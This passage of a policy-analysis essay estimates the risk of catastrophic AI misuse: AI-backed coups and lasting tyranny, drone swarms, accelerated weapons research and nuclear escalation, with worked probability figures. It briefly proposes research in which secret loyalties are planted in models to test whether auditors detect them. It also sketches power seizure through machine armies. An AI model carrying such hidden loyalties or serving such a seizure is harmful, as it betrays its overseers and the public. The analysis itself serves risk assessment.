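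AI could make this more likely by keeping bad rulers in power. The machines that replaced reluctant soldiers during a coup would also stop anyone from staging another. The regime described earlier causes 500,000 deaths a year, so it needs 20 years to reach ten million. If it has a 5% chance of falling each year, it has a 36% chance of lasting that long. If automated surveillance and machines that follow its orders cut the yearly chance of falling to 0.5%, its chance of lasting 20 years rises to 90%.

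Measures against terrorists could help such a regime. Martin describes a government that needs surveillance to stop people with dangerous AI, then later expands it into a means of control. He still considers worldwide totalitarianism implausible, because totalitarian states are rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism seems more likely. Anyone who claims a national coup would spread worldwide has to explain how the new rulers would defeat or intimidate every other large state.

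Counting deaths misses much of what is wrong with a lasting tyranny. A regime that imprisons its critics and controls what everyone reads might kill few people. An alternative is to count the years people live under the regime. A tyranny over 300 million people for 50 years covers 15 billion person-years. If each year is 5% worse than it would otherwise have been, the loss equals 750 million years of life. At 40 years per premature death, that is equivalent to about 19 million deaths, which is above the threshold. If each year is only 1% worse, the loss is equivalent to fewer than four million deaths.

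Nobody can measure that percentage, and people who value freedom differently will choose very different numbers. Billions of people already live under governments they can't vote out, so a high percentage would mean that several global catastrophes are happening now. Deaths are therefore the better measure for comparing a coup with an epidemic. But a permanent tyranny may deserve a separate category, and Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers more than extinction, provides one.

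Most of the missing evidence concerns institutions. Researchers could plant secret loyalties in models and measure how often independent auditors find them. Governments could publish how much of their security forces' work AI does and who has the authority to change the AI's instructions. Together, this evidence would show how close a plotter is to being able to seize power without anyone else's consent, though it would not give the probability of a coup.

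### Drone swarms

New weapons could give a state or a terrorist group another way to kill large numbers of people. Armies already have weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human operator, and Israel used a swarm of drones in Gaza in 2021. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke conclude that such weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years.

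Cost alone might not prevent a catastrophic drone attack. Anthony Aguirre estimates that a small armed drone could cost as little as $100. If half of the drones succeed and delivery doubles the price, an attack that causes 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. At the same rates, killing ten million people would take 20 million drones and cost $4 billion, assuming that every casualty dies. Many governments could afford that. Alexey Turchin, however, suggests that the price would have to fall below $1 per drone before fleets on a catastrophic scale became viable.

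Manufacturing is a more serious barrier. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, so making 20 million would take four years at that rate. Very small drones would be easier to make in huge numbers, but they lack the power, range and payload to do much more than reconnaissance.

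The 2019 forecast was badly wrong. Ukraine's government says the country made more than a million drones in 2024, although people pilot most of them. The argument from manufacturing is the part of the chapter that this weakens most. That output doesn't show that anyone could deliver 20 million autonomous drones to crowded cities, and defenders have also learned from the war. If defences stopped 95% of the drones instead of half, the attacker would need 200 million.

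Maas and colleagues also doubt that states would want such a weapon for mass killing, since states already have more destructive ones. They cite an estimate that a swarm could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not most modern nuclear weapons. Terrorists have fewer alternatives, but they would find it very hard to gather millions of drones unnoticed. A smaller swarm could spread a biological agent or attack a nuclear power station, but the agent would cause most of the deaths, and attacking a power station doesn't necessarily require autonomous weapons.

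Drone swarms may be more dangerous as a replacement for soldiers than as a weapon of mass killing. A ruler who wants obedience needs only enough drones to make protest look suicidal, not enough to kill ten million people. Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the cases that need more research. A full case would need current production figures, tests against realistic defences, and evidence of how many drones it takes to control a city.

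### Faster weapons research

AI could also help a state invent new weapons. Martin considers biological weapons and cyberattacks the main dangers in the near term, followed by drones, automated command and faster weapons research. He puts advanced nuclear arms, weapons built from microscopic machines and weapons in orbit further off. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, which summarises his study, explains this order partly by hardware, since an AI system can improve the design of a pathogen or malware much faster than anyone can build a drone factory.

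New weapons can arrive quickly without AI. According to 80,000 Hours, physicists first described nuclear weapons in theory only twelve years before the attack on Hiroshima. But research was only part of the work, and AI would speed up building and testing much less. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, four for research and six for building and testing. AI that makes the research ten times faster cuts the total to 6.4 years, and speeding up the research further could not bring it below six.

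A second way to destroy a country may change little for a state that already has thousands of nuclear weapons. The danger is greater if the new weapon protects its owner from retaliation, or if many other states can copy it. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries about copying because weapons such as pathogens, unlike nuclear weapons, may be cheap to develop and hard to regulate. If ten states each had a 0.1% chance of using such a weapon in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would use it that year would be almost 1%.

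This route has the least public evidence. Weapons programmes are secret, so nobody outside them can measure how much time AI saves. Someone making the case would need to name a weapon, estimate how long each stage of its development takes now, and show which stages AI shortens. A list of imagined future weapons would not be enough, because it gives no reason to expect any particular one to work.

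### Nuclear escalation

A 1962 American plan for nuclear war, cited by Maas and colleagues, would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Smoke from burning cities could also cool the climate and ruin harvests. Maas and colleagues also cite an estimate that even a limited war could put two billion people at risk of starvation, though scientists still dispute the models behind such figures. RAND found that nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, but deaths on this scale would still be a global catastrophe.

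A full case would have to explain why AI would make such a war more likely. Maas and colleagues distinguish several ways a conflict can escalate. In *intentional* escalation, a state knowingly takes a dangerous step because it expects to gain. In *inadvertent* escalation, it acts on false information. *Accidental* escalation happens without a properly informed decision to launch. In *catalytic* escalation, a third party provokes two others into war.

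The table lists their six ways AI could raise the risk. The last column is our own judgement.

| Where AI enters | How it could raise the risk | Misuse, accident or rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| launch decisions and target lists | the system acts on a false alarm | accident |
| the pace of conflict | leaders have less time to check a warning | accident, made worse by rivalry |
| supporting systems, such as power grids | a failure spreads to nuclear command | accident |
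| public information and intelligence | a leader believes fake evidence of an attack | misuse if someone planted it |
| cyberattacks on nuclear command | an intrusion disrupts command or looks like the start of a war | misuse, though the war may be unintended |
| tracking a rival's nuclear forces | a state thinks it can strike first and survive | misuse if it strikes, rivalry if its enemy only fears a strike |

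The clearest cases of misuse are catalytic, meaning that a third party tries to start a war between two others. A terrorist group or another state could use AI to fake a leader's voice or break into an early-warning system, hoping that two nuclear powers would destroy each other. It wouldn't need a weapon of its own, but it would have to fool governments that can compare their satellite and radar data and telephone the other side.

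The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, mostly examines how AI changes human decisions. Staff may trust a computer's output too much when it looks certain, or ignore it when it is correct. Faster systems leave less time to consult anyone, and leaders may fear that waiting will lose them the advantage. Nobody can undo a strike. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly treated a satellite warning of an American attack as false, and a faster system might have given him less time to doubt it.

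These are good reasons for concern about military AI, but most of them describe accidents. Counting every AI-related nuclear war as misuse would greatly overstate the risk of misuse. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that a government that expects its rival to gain a permanent lead in AI might attack the rival's data centres before that happens. Such an attack would be deliberate, but it may not count as misuse, because AI would be the reason for it and not necessarily the weapon.

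Automation could also make war less likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that automated command might lower the risk in some scenarios by making decisions more precise and considered, though faster escalation and sophisticated attacks could raise it in others. 80,000 Hours says that better sensors could prevent false alarms like the one in 1983.

Which effect is larger depends on how often false alarms happen and how often leaders act on them. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years and a 1% chance of responding to each with nuclear weapons. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is then one in 1,000. If AI halves the number of false alarms but leaves leaders so little time that the chance of responding rises to 5%, the risk rises to one in 400. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, the risk falls to one in 2,000, even with a 5% chance of responding.

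All those numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to get even with access to military secrets. Maas and colleagues found few signs that any state wanted to automate launch decisions, though the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for launching its arsenal if it lost contact with the Kremlin. A war game could supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers could randomly give some teams of officers AI advice and less time to decide, then compare how often each team escalated. Officers know a game isn't real, so the results would be better for comparing the teams than for estimating the chance of war.

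### Deterrence and survival

The usual objection is that states want to survive. A government that starts a nuclear war can expect the other side to destroy its cities, and AI doesn't change that unless it lets the attacker find and destroy almost all of the enemy's nuclear weapons. Suppose an enemy has ten submarines at sea, and AI gives the attacker a 90% chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is still 65%, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

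So deterrence should hold against a leader who calculates correctly, but it is weaker against one who overrates his own technology or thinks the enemy is about to strike. 80,000 Hours cites research suggesting that belief in the enemy's abilities may be enough for an arms race to upset the balance before anyone deploys the new systems. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents. It doesn't protect a country from its own rulers either, since citizens have no missiles to retaliate with, and a dictator's wish to survive may even give him a reason to seize more power.

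A second objection is that nothing like this has happened before. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. Those 81 years are evidence against a high risk. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 3.6% throughout, the world would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding one. But at 1% a year, the chance would have been 44%, so we can't use the record to rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable. The record also isn't direct evidence about AI, which armed forces are only beginning to use in this way.

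Sceptics can also object that the scenarios depend on AI far beyond today's. This objection is strong for coups without human soldiers, which would require machines that can replace most of an army and a civil service. It is weaker for new pathogens and malware, and Martin's study suggests that many of the most dangerous abilities could arrive before fully transformative AI. It is weakest for nuclear escalation, because a hurried officer can misread the output of a fairly ordinary program, but that would be an accident rather than misuse. The scenarios that are most clearly misuse, such as a coup by one person with an army of machines under their control, tend to need the most advanced AI.
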